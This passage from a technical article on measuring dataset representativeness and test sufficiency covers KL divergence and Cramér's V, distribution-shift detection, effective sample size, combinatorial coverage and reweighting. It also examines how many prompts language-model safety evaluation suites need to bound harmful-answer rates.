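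Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues compare a dataset only with the part of the target operational domain (TOD) that lies inside the ODD. For a detector restricted to daylight, this excludes all night driving from the comparison, so a test set of daytime images could have a measured gap of 0.

### The German Aerospace Center study

Stefani and colleagues tried their procedure on two neural networks that produce instructions for a pilot to avoid another aircraft, one by turning and the other by climbing or descending. They reused 1.97 million rows of data from earlier simulations that nobody had designed to be representative. In those simulations, randomised flights began about 55 seconds before the aircraft would come closest, and the avoidance manoeuvre started at about 30 seconds.

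The team ranked real-world data first as a source for the reference distributions, but operational data take a long time to obtain, so they used expert knowledge and engineering assumptions instead. For example, they assumed a uniform distribution for the time to closest approach, because it counts down at a steady rate and the simulator records at fixed intervals. They assumed a normal distribution for the aircraft's vertical speed, because extreme climbs and descents are rare.

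They began with the chi-squared test, which EASA's guidance names as a suitable method. To see how it behaved, they applied it to the time to closest approach in the climb-or-descend data, a parameter that they knew to be almost uniform. The test rejected it for every number of bins they tried, with p-values many orders of magnitude below the 0.05 threshold. With this many rows, even a trivial deviation is statistically significant. (The rows are also successive moments of the same flights, so they are not the independent draws that the test assumes.) The team therefore kept KL divergence and V, and proposed five bands for each:

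| Band | KL divergence | V | Proposed meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | below 0.05 | below 0.10 | Strong evidence of representativeness |
| Good | 0.05 to 0.15 | 0.10 to 0.20 | Generally acceptable, with reasons |
| Moderate | 0.15 to 0.30 | 0.20 to 0.30 | Mitigation or targeted sampling recommended |
| Poor | 0.30 to 0.50 | 0.30 to 0.40 | Coverage argument weakened |
| Fail | 0.50 or more | 0.40 or more | Claim of representativeness at risk |

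The thresholds are rules of thumb, not regulatory limits, and whether the bands are useful as grades is a separate question. The pedestrian detector's test set would be graded Poor by KL and Fail by V.

Most parameters had 100 bins, and the intruder's speed had 20. The team gave empty bins a share of one in a million before computing KL divergence.

| Parameter | Assumed distribution | Bins filled | KL divergence | V |
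|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative altitude | Normal | 89.65% | 1.0382 (Fail) | 0.1682 (Good) |
| Own vertical speed | Normal | 64.35% | 1.5507 (Fail) | 0.2357 (Moderate) |
| Time to closest approach, vertical system | Uniform | 100% | 0.0002 (Excellent) | 0.0013 (Excellent) |
| Range to the other aircraft | Uniform | 100% | 0.0236 (Excellent) | 0.0212 (Excellent) |
| Bearing | Uniform | 99.41% | 1.1164 (Fail) | 0.2782 (Moderate) |
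| Relative heading | Uniform | 95.29% | 1.1599 (Fail) | 0.5563 (Fail) |
| Intruder's speed | Uniform | 100% | 0.0444 (Excellent) | 0.0202 (Excellent) |
| Time to closest approach, horizontal system | Uniform | 100% | 0.0019 (Excellent) | 0.0060 (Excellent) |

For relative altitude, the simulated flights filled about 90% of the bins, so a check on coverage alone would have suggested that the data were adequate. But most of the data had altitude differences within 500 feet, while the assumed normal distribution spread over about 2,800 feet in each direction. KL divergence detected the missing data at middle altitudes. Stefani and colleagues acknowledge that the assumed distribution may be partly responsible for the mismatch, because real encounters also cluster near small altitude differences. A Fail can therefore mean that either the data or the assumption is wrong, and the distance alone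 does not show which.

Under the team's final rule, every bin must first contain at least one observation. Then both measures must be Good or better, or within the tolerance that the parameter's importance for safety requires. Altitude fails the first step, so its V of 0.17 does not count. Oddly, the dataset is Good by one measure and Fail by the other, which the paper attributes to the empty bins inflating KL divergence.

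### Checking the published values of V

The paper does not include the following check, which suggests a different explanation. When two distributions are close, KL divergence is approximately half of V squared, so V should be near √(2 × KL). The four parameters with small KL values do not follow this rule:

| Parameter | √(2 × KL) | Published V | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range to the other aircraft | 0.217 | 0.0212 | 10.2 |
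| Time to closest approach, horizontal system | 0.062 | 0.0060 | 10.3 |
| Time to closest approach, vertical system | 0.020 | 0.0013 | about 15 |
| Intruder's speed | 0.298 | 0.0202 | 14.8 |

For range and for time in the horizontal system, the published V is about ten times too low, probably because the team normalised it by the degrees of freedom as well as the sample size. With 100 bins the chi-squared test has 99 degrees of freedom, and √99 is 9.95. The discussion section describes V as normalised by the sample size "and the degrees of freedom", but the formula printed in the paper divides the chi-squared statistic by the sample size alone. With that formula V can exceed 1, as the paper correctly notes.

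The paper's chi-squared result supports this reading. Under the printed formula, a V of 0.0013 on at most 1.97 million rows implies a chi-squared statistic of about 3. With 99 degrees of freedom, the test rejects only above 123, yet it rejected this parameter.

The explanation is incomplete. The KL value for the vertical system's time has only one significant digit, so the ratio could be anywhere from 13 to 18, but even 13 is above 9.95. The intruder's speed has 20 bins, and √19 is about 4.4, far below 14.8.

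If the factor is √99, the ratings change. Under the printed formula, V would be about 1.7 for relative altitude and 2.8 for bearing, so both parameters would fail on both measures and the disagreement between the measures would disappear. Range to the other aircraft, however, would drop from Excellent to Moderate. Empty bins could not have explained the disagreement for bearing, because one empty bin out of 100 adds at most 0.09 to a KL divergence of 1.12.

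The divided version also fits these bands poorly, because the team adapted them from a scale that the statistician Jacob Cohen devised for the undivided version. If the target is uniform over 100 bins and the data fill only half of them, evenly, the undivided V is 1.0, which is a Fail. Dividing by √99 gives 0.1005, which counts as Good. The first step of the team's rule would still catch this case.

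Even with the printed formula, the two columns of bands do not match. A KL divergence just under 0.05 is rated Excellent, but the corresponding V is about 0.3, on the border between Moderate and Poor. Anyone who uses the bands should expect disagreements caused by the thresholds rather than the data.

### When the reference distribution is uncertain

So far the reference distribution has been a fixed list of shares. In practice it is an estimate, often from few records. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues propose a way to carry that uncertainty into the distance. An analyst starts with a prior guess at the share of each condition, y, and a prior strength, n₀, which states how many observations the guess is worth. After n real observations from deployment, of which k fall in a given condition, the estimated share of that condition is

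(n₀ × y + k) / (n₀ + n).

The analyst may not know how much to trust the guess, so the method uses a range of strengths, such as 5 to 20, and reports the distance as an interval.

Suppose the detector's manufacturer guesses a 30% night share and then logs 100 encounters with pedestrians, 40 of them at night. The estimated night share is 39.5% at strength 5 and 38.3% at strength 20. The total variation distance from the test set, which has a 10% night share, is then between 0.28 and 0.30. With only ten encounters, four of them at night, the interval widens to between 0.23 and 0.27, and a wide interval is a reason to collect more logs.

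The interval of 0.28 to 0.30 understates the real uncertainty because it shows only how the estimate changes with the prior strength. It does not include the sampling error in the night share, which has a standard error of about five percentage points for a sample of 100 encounters.

The published demonstration has five factors (weather, road, time of day, traffic and speed) with two levels each, giving 32 combined categories. It compares a suite of 1,600 scenarios with the estimated TOD and finds total variation distances of 0.0011, 0.0023 and 0.0045 at prior strengths of 5, 10 and 20. The paper concludes that the suite is highly representative, which is surprising because the suite deliberately oversamples bad weather, night and other difficult conditions.

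The likely reason is that the suite's own counts also served as the observations from deployment. The paper uses the same symbol for both and describes no separate operational sample. Let s be a category's share of the suite. If the 1,600 scenarios are also the observations, then k = 1,600 × s, and the difference between the estimate and the suite is

(n₀ × y + 1,600 × s) / (n₀ + 1,600) − s = n₀ / (n₀ + 1,600) × (y − s).

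The total variation distance is therefore n₀ / (n₀ + 1,600) times the distance between the suite and the prior guess. That factor is 0.0031, 0.0062 and 0.0123 for the three strengths. Dividing the published distances by it gives 0.37 every time, as it should if the formula is right. (The probabilities printed in the paper put the distance between suite and prior at about 0.11, not 0.37, and the reason for that difference is unclear.)

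Another check is to compare the published distances with the difference expected by chance. Even if the suite matched deployment perfectly, 1,600 independent records from the road would typically differ from it by about 0.05 across 32 categories, more than ten times the largest published distance.

The example shows how to compute the interval, and that a weak prior has little influence once there are 1,600 observations. Any suite treated this way would score close to 0, so the result doesn't show that the suite resembles real driving. The method still works if the observations come from somewhere other than the suite. Under future work, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues raise the related problem that the suite and the estimate of the TOD often come from the same limited real-world data, and that treating them as independent can hide biases they share.

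### Images and text

Comparing lists of shares requires labelled conditions. For unlabelled images or text, one can train a classifier to tell dataset samples from deployment samples and measure its accuracy on held-out samples. If its accuracy is no better than chance, it has found no difference. With equal numbers from each source, the best possible accuracy is ½ × (1 + total variation distance). In the detector example, a classifier given only the lighting could reach 65% by labelling every night image "deployment" and every other image "dataset". An accuracy of 90% implies a total variation distance of at least 0.80, within sampling error.

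A classifier two-sample test needs a new classifier for each comparison, and a weak classifier can miss a real difference. *Conformal C2ST* (2025) introduces a version that relies less on having a good classifier. In the paper's experiments on small photographs, this version was better than the ordinary test at telling clean images from blurred, distorted or noisy ones, even when the classifier was poor.

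A different approach uses a neural network to turn each sample into a list of numbers, called features, and measures the distance between the dataset's features and those of the deployment sample. A common measure is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). Its square is the average similarity between two samples from the dataset, plus the average similarity between two samples from deployment, minus twice the average similarity between one sample from each. If lighting were the only feature and similarity were 1 for equal lighting and 0 otherwise, the detector's squared MMD would be 0.82 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.58 = 0.18. To judge whether a value could be due to chance, one shuffles the samples between the two groups many times and counts how often the shuffled value is at least as large.

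The network that supplies the features greatly affects the measured gap. *Training with synthetic data for drone detection in thermal imagery* (2026) uses features from DINOv2, a general-purpose image network, because those from the older, more commonly used network agree poorly with human judgements of similarity. It also uses MMD instead of the popular Fréchet Inception Distance, which assumes normally distributed features and is biased by sample size.

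Another method compares only the model's outputs, and it detects different shifts. In *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024) simulated shifts in X-rays, mammograms and eye photographs. Comparing outputs worked best when the frequency of disease changed. When the mix of mammography machines changed, comparing outputs detected only 25% of the shifts in samples of 250 examinations, while comparing features detected at least 80% with any trained network. To tell the two causes apart, the team estimates the new disease frequency from the outputs, resamples the reference images to match it, and tests again. If the difference disappears, the change in disease frequency explains it.

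A large feature distance does not necessarily mean worse performance. In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) altered chest X-rays in 30 ways, such as blurring or darkening them, and ran two published classifiers on them. A test on features detected a change in 97% of cases, and a test on outputs did so in 52%. The team then changed the features directly, but only in directions that have no effect on the output of the classifier's final layer. All 18 outputs stayed the same to within rounding error, yet the feature test detected a change every time.

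The feature distance also predicted the deterioration in the classifiers' probability estimates no better than always guessing the average deterioration. The shift in output probabilities roughly halved the error of that guess. However, the feature distance had the lowest error in predicting how much the classifiers would lose their ability to rank sick patients above healthy ones. Both classifiers fell short of the team's preset quality threshold, but two further networks that passed a similar check gave the same result when the team changed only ignored features.

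A small distance can also mislead. *Decodable but Not Accessible* (Tran, 2026) tested methods for distinguishing images in an unfamiliar skin-lesion collection from held-back images in the familiar one. Scores based on each image's distance from the training data did worse than chance, with an AUC of about 0.40, because the unfamiliar images tended to lie closer to that data. Classifiers trained on the same features to separate the two collections reached 0.72 to 0.81. The test was demanding because the networks had been trained to make the collections hard to tell apart. But developers of medical systems deliberately train models this way to make them less dependent on the hospital or camera, and they should not then rely on distances in those models' features.

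For text, the main choice is what to turn into features. In *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) compared real users of a chatbot with language models that played users. They had a model describe how the user behaved in each conversation, converted the descriptions into features, grouped these into 500 clusters, and compared the shares of real and simulated conversations in each cluster. They computed KL divergence in both directions. The divergence in one direction rises when simulated users lack behaviour that real users show, and the divergence in the other rises when simulated users show behaviour that real users rarely do.

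The distance between two groups of real users provides a baseline for judging the simulators. On coding tasks, the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two groups was 0.028, while the closest of 24 simulators had a divergence of 0.246 from real users. These values are useful mainly relative to each other, because most of the published Jensen-Shannon values exceed the maximum allowed by the paper's formulas, which is half the average of the two KL divergences. A simple classifier separated real from simulated users with an accuracy of 91% to nearly 100%, depending on the simulator.

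When the team instead took features directly from the conversations, the distances were low for every simulator. The simulated users had been given the real users' goals, so the conversations covered the same topics and looked alike on the surface. A developer who measured only these distances would have concluded that the simulators were good.

The measured gap depends just as much on what the dataset is compared with. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) compares two public collections of harmful requests, used to test chatbots for safety, with 9,089 real user queries. Prompts within the collections had an average similarity of 0.19, while the similarity between the collections and real use was 0.055. The collections are clearly unlike ordinary use, but the paper acknowledges that they may still resemble real attacks. Measuring that would require a sample of real attacks.

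### What a comparison of inputs cannot detect

A dataset can match deployment on every variable separately and still contain combinations of those variables in different proportions. Suppose 40% of pedestrians appear at night and 20% in rain, both in a new test set for the detector and in deployment, but 2% appear on rainy nights in the test set and 15% in deployment. Every single-variable distance is 0, but the total variation distance over the four combinations of time of day and weather is 0.13 × 4 / 2 = 0.26. If the detector misses 1% of pedestrians by day in any weather, 7% on dry nights and 27% on rainy nights, its miss rate is 3.8% on the test set and 6.4% in deployment.

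Stefani and colleagues compare one parameter at a time, so a dataset could be rated Excellent on every parameter and still have the wrong share of rainy nights. Their separate completeness check covers combinations, but it would not show whether each has the right share. A distance over joint categories, like the one the Warwick group uses, detects the mismatch if weather and time of day are both recorded and there are enough data to estimate the share of each combination.

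Comparing inputs, whether one variable at a time or jointly, cannot detect a pure concept shift, in which only the correct answers change. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (Pullu, Arslan and colleagues, 2026) tested this on five families of artificial data in which the rule for the correct answer changes but the distribution of inputs does not. Chi-squared, KL and Jensen-Shannon comparisons of single variables detected no change in four of the families, and detected one in the fifth only because of a flaw in the program that generated the data. MMD and other multivariate tests detected the change in all five, because the researchers included the correct answers along with the inputs.

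The team then took 137.5 million rows from the Turkish online shop Trendyol and added artificial answers generated by a rule that changed partway through. When the change was strong, an approximate version of MMD flagged 80% of the affected segments and 3% of the unaffected ones. When the change altered fewer than 0.6% of the answers, no test was reliable. The strong change was also easier to detect than many real ones, because the two rules produced positive answers at different rates (22% and 45%), so counting the positive answers would have revealed part of the change.

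A test set that matches the estimated real-world frequency of each answer can still overstate how well a system performs in deployment. *Prior-matched evaluation of operational Earth-observation classifiers* (2026) describes a system that finds underwater waves in satellite radar images. Its developers built a test set with the estimated real-world proportion of wave images. On that test set, 92.7% of the system's detections were correct, compared with 79.4% in operation. The estimated proportion may have been wrong, or the images may have differed in other ways.

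*Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) gives the standard formula for splitting a change in performance into two parts, which requires correct answers for some deployment cases. The first part is the change the new mix of inputs would cause if the error rate for each input stayed the same. The second is the change in those error rates, averaged over the new mix. In the street-lighting example, the detector's miss rate rises from 1.7% in the test to 5.4% in use. When inputs are grouped into "day" and "night", the new mix accounts for 2.1 percentage points of that rise, and the other 1.6 appear as a change in the night miss rate from 8% to 12%.

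Once someone records the street lighting, the team can attribute all 3.7 points to the mix of inputs and knows to collect images of unlit roads. Without that record, the 3.7 points could be mistaken for a sign that the detector had become worse at night or that the correct answers had changed.

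## How much data is enough for rare and combined conditions?

A developer whose test set contains few rainy nights will usually want to collect more data. If every encounter in deployment has the same chance of entering the dataset, the error of an average shrinks as the dataset grows, but it soon stops shrinking if the collection process favours some encounters over others.

### Why size does not cure a skewed sample

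In the pedestrian detector's test set, 10% of pedestrians appeared at night, compared with 40% in deployment, so the measured miss rate was 1.7% when the true rate was 3.8%. A dataset's effective sample size is the number of perfectly representative observations that would give an equally accurate estimate. For the raw average miss rate, the effective sample size is about 80 with 1,000 test pedestrians and about 83 with a million in the same proportions.

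Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives an exact formula for the error. Suppose a population contains N cases, the dataset records n of them, and f = n / N. Then

average in the dataset − average in the population = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ.

Here σ is the standard deviation of the outcome across the population. The "data defect correlation", ρ, is the correlation across the population between the outcome and an indicator that is 1 for recorded cases and 0 for all others. The formula is an algebraic identity, so it holds however the cases were chosen, provided the recorded values are correct.

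A random sample of m cases, if it is a small part of the population, has a typical error of σ / √m. Setting this equal to the error above and solving for m gives the effective sample size:

f / (1 − f) × 1 / ρ².

Suppose a company has records of one million interactions out of 100 million, and ρ is −0.005. Then f is 0.01, and the records are worth 0.0101 / 0.000025, or about 400 random interactions.

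Even a correlation of 0.005 can substantially bias an estimate when f is small. If 1% of all interactions are failures, the formula gives a failure rate of about 0.5% in the records. This means failed interactions were about half as likely to be recorded as successful ones, which could easily happen if users who hit a failure tend to close the program before it saves a log. An analyst who treated the million records as a random sample would report a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.49% to 0.52%, about half the true rate.

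The error is ρ × √(N − 1) times the standard error of a random sample of the same size, or 50 times here. Population size normally has little effect on the error because random selection keeps ρ close to 1 / √N, which is 0.0001 in this example. Without random selection, ρ can be much larger. Meng estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between supporting Donald Trump and reporting it in a large survey before the 2016 US election. At that correlation, answers from 1% of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, give an estimate about as accurate as one from a random sample of 400.

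Calculating ρ requires information about the cases missing from the dataset, because the indicator is 1 for every case the dataset contains. For a deployed system, the developer could draw a few hundred interactions at random, label them all, and compare their failure rate with the rate in the larger collection.

Rare failures are especially easy to miss. If one interaction in 10,000 fails, a random sample of one million would contain about 100 failures. But a correlation of only −0.001 between whether an interaction is recorded and whether it fails is enough for the million records to contain none, by the limits Meng gives for this correlation (ρ).

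### The vaccine surveys

Researchers can rarely check a large, skewed dataset against the truth. They could do so for the American vaccination campaign of 2021 because the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) counted the doses. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three online surveys with the CDC's figures for adults who had received a first dose.

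| Survey | Typical number of responses | How it found people | Overestimate by mid-May 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi-Facebook | 250,000 a week | Active Facebook users | 17 percentage points |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 a wave | Households with a known phone number or email address | 14 points |
| Axios-Ipsos | 1,000 a wave | Panel recruited by post, with tablets for people without internet access | 4.2 points |

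The Facebook survey had an effective sample size of less than 10 in April 2021. As a rough check, the variance of a yes-or-no answer is at most 0.25 and the survey's error was 0.17, so the effective sample size is at most about 0.25 / 0.17², or 9. The confidence intervals of the smallest survey contained the CDC figure in 10 of its 11 waves.

The Household Pulse result shows that checking a dataset one variable at a time can miss a large bias. After weighting, the survey's respondents matched the adult population on age, sex, race and education, but it still overestimated vaccination by 14 points. Within those groups, vaccinated people were presumably more likely to respond. The Facebook survey did not weight on race or education, and the share of people without a college degree was nearly 20 points lower in its sample than in the population. But poor weighting explains little of its error.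 When Bradley and colleagues reweighted one wave of the Axios-Ipsos survey using only age and gender, as in the final stage of the Facebook weighting, it overestimated vaccination by 2 points, while the Facebook survey overestimated it by 11 points at that time.

*Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* found the same pattern in India, where a survey with a median of 25,000 responses had an average error of 37%, while one with 2,700 had an average error of 14%. But small surveys are not automatically better. Bradley and colleagues looked at three further small or medium-sized surveys and found that two missed the CDC figure. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* compared 34 German surveys with official vaccination rates and found a median error of 9.8 points, with 29 surveys significantly off. A developer therefore has to check a dataset's size and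 skew separately.

### What a test with no failures establishes

Even with a perfectly random sample, a developer needs many trials to show that failures are rare. Suppose a system fails in a fraction p of cases. The probability that it passes n independent trials, drawn as in deployment, is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If each trial fails independently with probability p, the probability of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. For small p, this is close to e⁻ⁿᵖ, which falls to 5% when np is about 3, since ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0. So if n trials produce no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3 / n. For a bound of 1%, the exact calculation gives 299 trials without a failure, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 5%.

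The 95% describes the test procedure. A system that fails 1% of the time or more would pass all 299 trials in at most 5% of attempts. The chance that this particular system fails less than 1% of the time also depends on how likely a bad system was before testing, so it isn't necessarily 95%. If one trial fails, the developer needs 473 trials in total for the same bound. Fixing the fault and rerunning the same 299 trials doesn't restore the original bound, because the developer has adapted the system to those trials.

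The bound also depends on drawing the trials as they occur in deployment. Suppose the detector's successor passes 300 tests, 30 of them at night. For night driving alone, the bound is roughly 3 / 30, or 10%. Since 40% of encounters happen at night, misses at night alone could amount to

0.4 × 10% = 4%

of all encounters, four times the bound of 1% that 300 clean trials appear to give. If none of the 300 tests had been at night, the result would be compatible with missing every pedestrian after dark.

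Trials must also be independent. A set of 1,000 test images might show only 100 pedestrians, each in ten consecutive video frames, and a detector that finds a pedestrian in one frame will probably find the same person in the next. The usual correction divides the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the number of trials in each group and r is the correlation between outcomes within a group. With m = 10 and r = 0.9, the 1,000 images provide about as much information as 110 independent ones.

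### Eight evaluation suites for language models

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (July 2026), Bandana Kaur of APIsec Research Labs applied these limits to eight suites of 250 to 2,100 prompts that people cite as evidence that a language model is safe to release. Kaur calculated how often a model with a given rate of harmful answers would produce none during testing.

| True rate of harmful answers | Clean trials needed for a 5% chance of a false pass | Chance of a clean result on 520 prompts | Chance of a clean result on 2,100 prompts |
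|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 0.5% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 59.4% | 12.2% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 94.9% | 81.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 99.5% | 97.9% |

Seven of the eight suites have enough prompts to rule out a rate of 1%, but none has enough to rule out 0.1%. A clean result is therefore real evidence about common harms. On 520 prompts, it multiplies the odds that the rate is 0.5% rather than 1% by about 14. It multiplies the odds of 0.05% rather than 0.1% by only 1.3, so someone who was unsure between those two rates before the test should be almost as unsure after it.

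Comparing two models takes more data than bounding the rate of one. An evaluator needs about 3,700 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 1% to 0.5%. With the eight suites, the chance of detecting it ranges from 15% to 59%.

The audit used only the number of prompts in each suite. Kaur assumed rates of harm based on published estimates and did not run the suites on any model. The calculations also treat every prompt as an independent trial, which overstates the effective sample size because many suites contain paraphrases of the same request. If a 520-prompt suite consists of families of ten with a correlation of 0.1 within each family, it is equivalent to about 274 independent prompts, fewer than the 299 needed for a 1% rate. The suites also measure different things. One contains safe requests that a model ought to answer, and another is a multiple-choice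 test of knowledge.

The most consequential assumption is that the prompts resemble actual use. Kaur notes that without an argument linking the suite to deployment, a clean result places no upper bound on the rate of harm in deployment, because the failures may all occur on kinds of prompts that the suite barely covers. The rate may be lower in deployment because the test prompts are harder than anything ordinary users type, but an evaluator would need evidence for this beyond the number of prompts.

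Published results do not always make clear what counts as a trial. Kaur gives the example of Claude 2, for which Anthropic reported that 4 of 328 prompts (1.2%) had led to a response more harmful than a standard refusal. Anthropic had sampled five responses for each prompt. Users receive individual responses, but readers cannot work out the share of responses that were harmful from the published numbers.

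Expert testing is an alternative to adding more prompts. Suppose a team of experts can get a harmful answer out of an unsafe model in 90% of its campaigns, and out of an acceptable model in 10%. One unsuccessful campaign then shifts the odds by a factor of nine towards "acceptable". With a fixed set of prompts, the same shift would take about 4,400 clean results if the unsafe model gave harmful answers to 0.1% of prompts and the acceptable model to 0.05%. These percentages are illustrative. A laboratory has to measure the team's success rate on a model that it knows to be unsafe, and also estimate the rate for an acceptable model, which Kaur considers harder. The outcome helps to decide which kind of model the team was testing, but doesn't give a failure rate for ordinary use.

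### Covering combinations

Rare conditions often arise when several fairly common ones coincide. An operational design domain (ODD) with ten factors and four levels per factor has 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 full combinations, usually too many to test even once each. But it has only 720 pairs of levels from different factors, because there are 45 ways to choose two factors and 16 pairs of levels for each choice. Each test covers 45 of these pairs, and a few dozen well-chosen tests can cover all 720. Engineers call this pairwise coverage, a form of combinatorial coverage.

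Random collection captures rare pairs of conditions slowly. If two levels each occur independently in 1% of encounters, they occur together in one encounter in 10,000. A developer would need to record about 30,000 random encounters to have a 95% chance of seeing the pair at least once.

Combinatorial testing comes from conventional software, where a fault usually appears every time its triggering combination occurs. Some faults need a combination of more than two factors. LogiGear Magazine's *Combinatorial Software Testing* describes a review of 15 years of medical device recalls by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). One device failed only when a particular dose, day count, pump setting and battery status coincided. Testing every pair of factors would probably have missed this fault.

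European aviation guidance anticipates pairwise coverage for learned systems, according to Stefani and colleagues' work on KL divergence. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper by the same group, is stricter and requires at least one data point in every relevant combination of all the parameters. The group applied this rule to the collision-avoidance system that tells a pilot to climb or descend.

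The team divided relative altitude into 100 bins, the aircraft's own vertical speed into 32 and the time to closest approach into 60, which makes 192,000 combinations. They then removed those that could not lead to a collision. For example, an aircraft can change altitude by at most about 53 feet per second, so with ten seconds left, two aircraft more than about 630 feet apart vertically cannot come within the danger threshold of 100 feet. They also removed encounters in which the aircraft were already moving apart vertically. That left 76,416 combinations.

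The dataset's 1.97 million rows covered 2,001 of these combinations, or 2.6%. Before the reduction, the rows had covered 6,455 of the 192,000, with an average of about 300 rows per covered combination, but more than two thirds of those 6,455 turned out to be irrelevant. The group's checks on single parameters had made the coverage look far better than it was, because the simulated flights filled every bin for time and about 90% of the bins for altitude.

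The reduction involves judgement. The system has two more inputs, the other aircraft's vertical speed and the previous instruction to the pilot, which would raise the count to 55 million. The team treated each as a single bin because the other aircraft flew level in the simulations and the previous instruction does not describe the geometry of the encounter. But the previous instruction can affect the next one, so a covered combination may have been tested after only one of the nine possible instructions. Dropping encounters where the aircraft are moving apart is also debatable, because a wrong instruction could create a conflict.

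One data point per combination of conditions establishes little about a learned system, because such systems often fail only some of the time under the same conditions. If a detector misses 27% of pedestrians on rainy nights, it will pass a single test 73% of the time. Ten independent tests have a 96% chance of including at least one miss. Stefani and colleagues accept that coverage means only that a combination has been exercised, and that coverage is necessary but not sufficient for safety.

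Requiring more tests for each pair is practical up to a point. A balanced set of 4,800 tests can contain each of the 720 pairs 300 times. If all the tests pass, the upper bound on each pair's failure rate is about 1%, given the mix of other factors in the set. With so many bounds, some will be wrong. If every pair had a true failure rate of 1%, about 35 of the 720 would still pass all 300 of their tests. Applying the same standard to every full combination would take more than 300 million tests.

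### Whether pair coverage predicts failures

NIST researchers and their colleagues at Virginia Tech have been adapting combinatorial coverage to machine learning. *Combinatorial Testing Metrics for Machine Learning* (Lanus, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) introduced a measure of the combinations that appear in one dataset but not in another, to predict whether a model trained on the second will work on the first. *Measurements to Improve AI/ML Training Data Sets* describes a model that lost accuracy when its developers moved it from a larger dataset to a smaller one, a drop the measure could have predicted. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Cody, Lanus and colleagues, 2022) used images of handwritten digits to show that coverage can help select training sets that make a model more robust and test sets that are harder for it.

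Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025) point out that a model learns from repeated examples, so one appearance of a combination in the training data may not affect its behaviour. They measured how often each combination occurred instead of whether it occurred, and trained several classical algorithms on data in which some combinations were more frequent than others. The imbalance sometimes lowered performance and sometimes raised it. Standard measures of feature importance did not predict the effect, and adding data did not always remove it. This was a pilot study on one dataset, but it gives reason to doubt that a coverage percentage predicts performance.

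Tests of conditions singly and in pairs can predict a model's average accuracy on larger combinations. *TestifAI* (Arif, Hartung and colleagues, 2026) altered images and text at several levels of severity, for example by blurring an image or changing its contrast. Such alterations often interact, so multiplying the accuracies under each one (90% × 80% × 70% = 50.4%) may not give the accuracy under all three. *TestifAI* instead trained a second model on the results of tests with one or two alterations and used it to predict the results with three or four. On five tasks, the error in predicted average accuracy was below 7%, and the method needed 60% to 80% fewer runs of the model under test.

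An error of that size is acceptable for a rough estimate of a model's robustness, but it is too large for a detector that misses 1% of pedestrians by day. Even an accurate average can hide a severe failure under one combination of conditions.

Arif, Hartung and colleagues (2026), in *TESTNAV*, looked for such individual failures. They applied four kinds of alteration, each at six levels including "none", and ran all 1,296 combinations on an image classifier, a paraphrase detector and a code-writing program. They wanted combinations that greatly reduce performance while leaving the input close to the original, since failure on an unrecognisable image is expected. The best combinations, meaning those that no other combination beats on one criterion without doing worse on the other, involved from one to four alterations at once. A tester who stopped at pairs would have run only 171 of the 1,296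 combinations and missed some of the most informative failures. Even a guided search had to run between 36% and 89% of all the combinations to find the complete set of best ones.

These studies support using pair coverage to find gaps in a dataset. None shows that a model will rarely fail in use once its test set covers every pair. The studies also used artificial alterations and did not sample combinations according to how often they occur in deployment. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* argues more generally that, without information about frequencies, the results of combinatorial testing have no link to the conditions of use. A tester can restore the link afterwards by weighting the results, though this makes them somewhat less precise.

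### Oversampling and the cost of reweighting

Suppose rainy nights make up 1% of encounters and the developer wants 299 clean trials on rainy nights. Random collection would need about 29,900 encounters, while collecting only on rainy nights would need 299. Oversampling like this is often the only practical way to study a rare condition, and the developer can then correct the overall average by reweighting the results by condition.

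Weights reduce the effective sample size because a few heavily weighted cases come to dominate the average. Bradley and colleagues give the standard formula,

n / (1 + CV²),

where CV is the standard deviation of the weights divided by their mean. In the detector's test set, 100 night pedestrians have a weight of 4 and 900 day pedestrians a weight of 0.67. The mean weight is 1 and so is the variance, which leaves an effective sample size of 1,000 / 2 = 500.

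That formula assumes outcomes vary equally in every condition, but the detector's results vary more at night, where it misses 8% of pedestrians, than by day, where it misses 1%. Given this difference, the reweighted average is as precise as one from about 300 random encounters. The table gives both figures for different shares of night tests, with the night share always reweighted to 40%.

| Night tests out of 1,000 | Weight of a night test | Effective size by the formula | Effective size for the miss rate | Standard error of the miss rate |
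|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | 61 | 31 | 3.4 points |
| 100 | 4 | 500 | 300 | 1.1 points |
| 400 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,030 | 0.59 points |
| 500 | 0.8 | 962 | 1,190 | 0.55 points |
| 650 | 0.62 | 785 | 1,290 | 0.53 points |

Correcting a test set loses a lot of precision when the set has too few night images. When it has somewhat too many, the formula gives only a small loss. In this case the estimate is even more precise than one from a random sample of the same size, because the extra tests are on night images, where failures are concentrated. For a fixed number of tests, the best share for each condition is proportional to its share of deployment multiplied by the standard deviation of the outcome in that condition, which here gives about 65% at night. A developer has to guess the miss rates beforehand to use this rule, so a small trial run helps.

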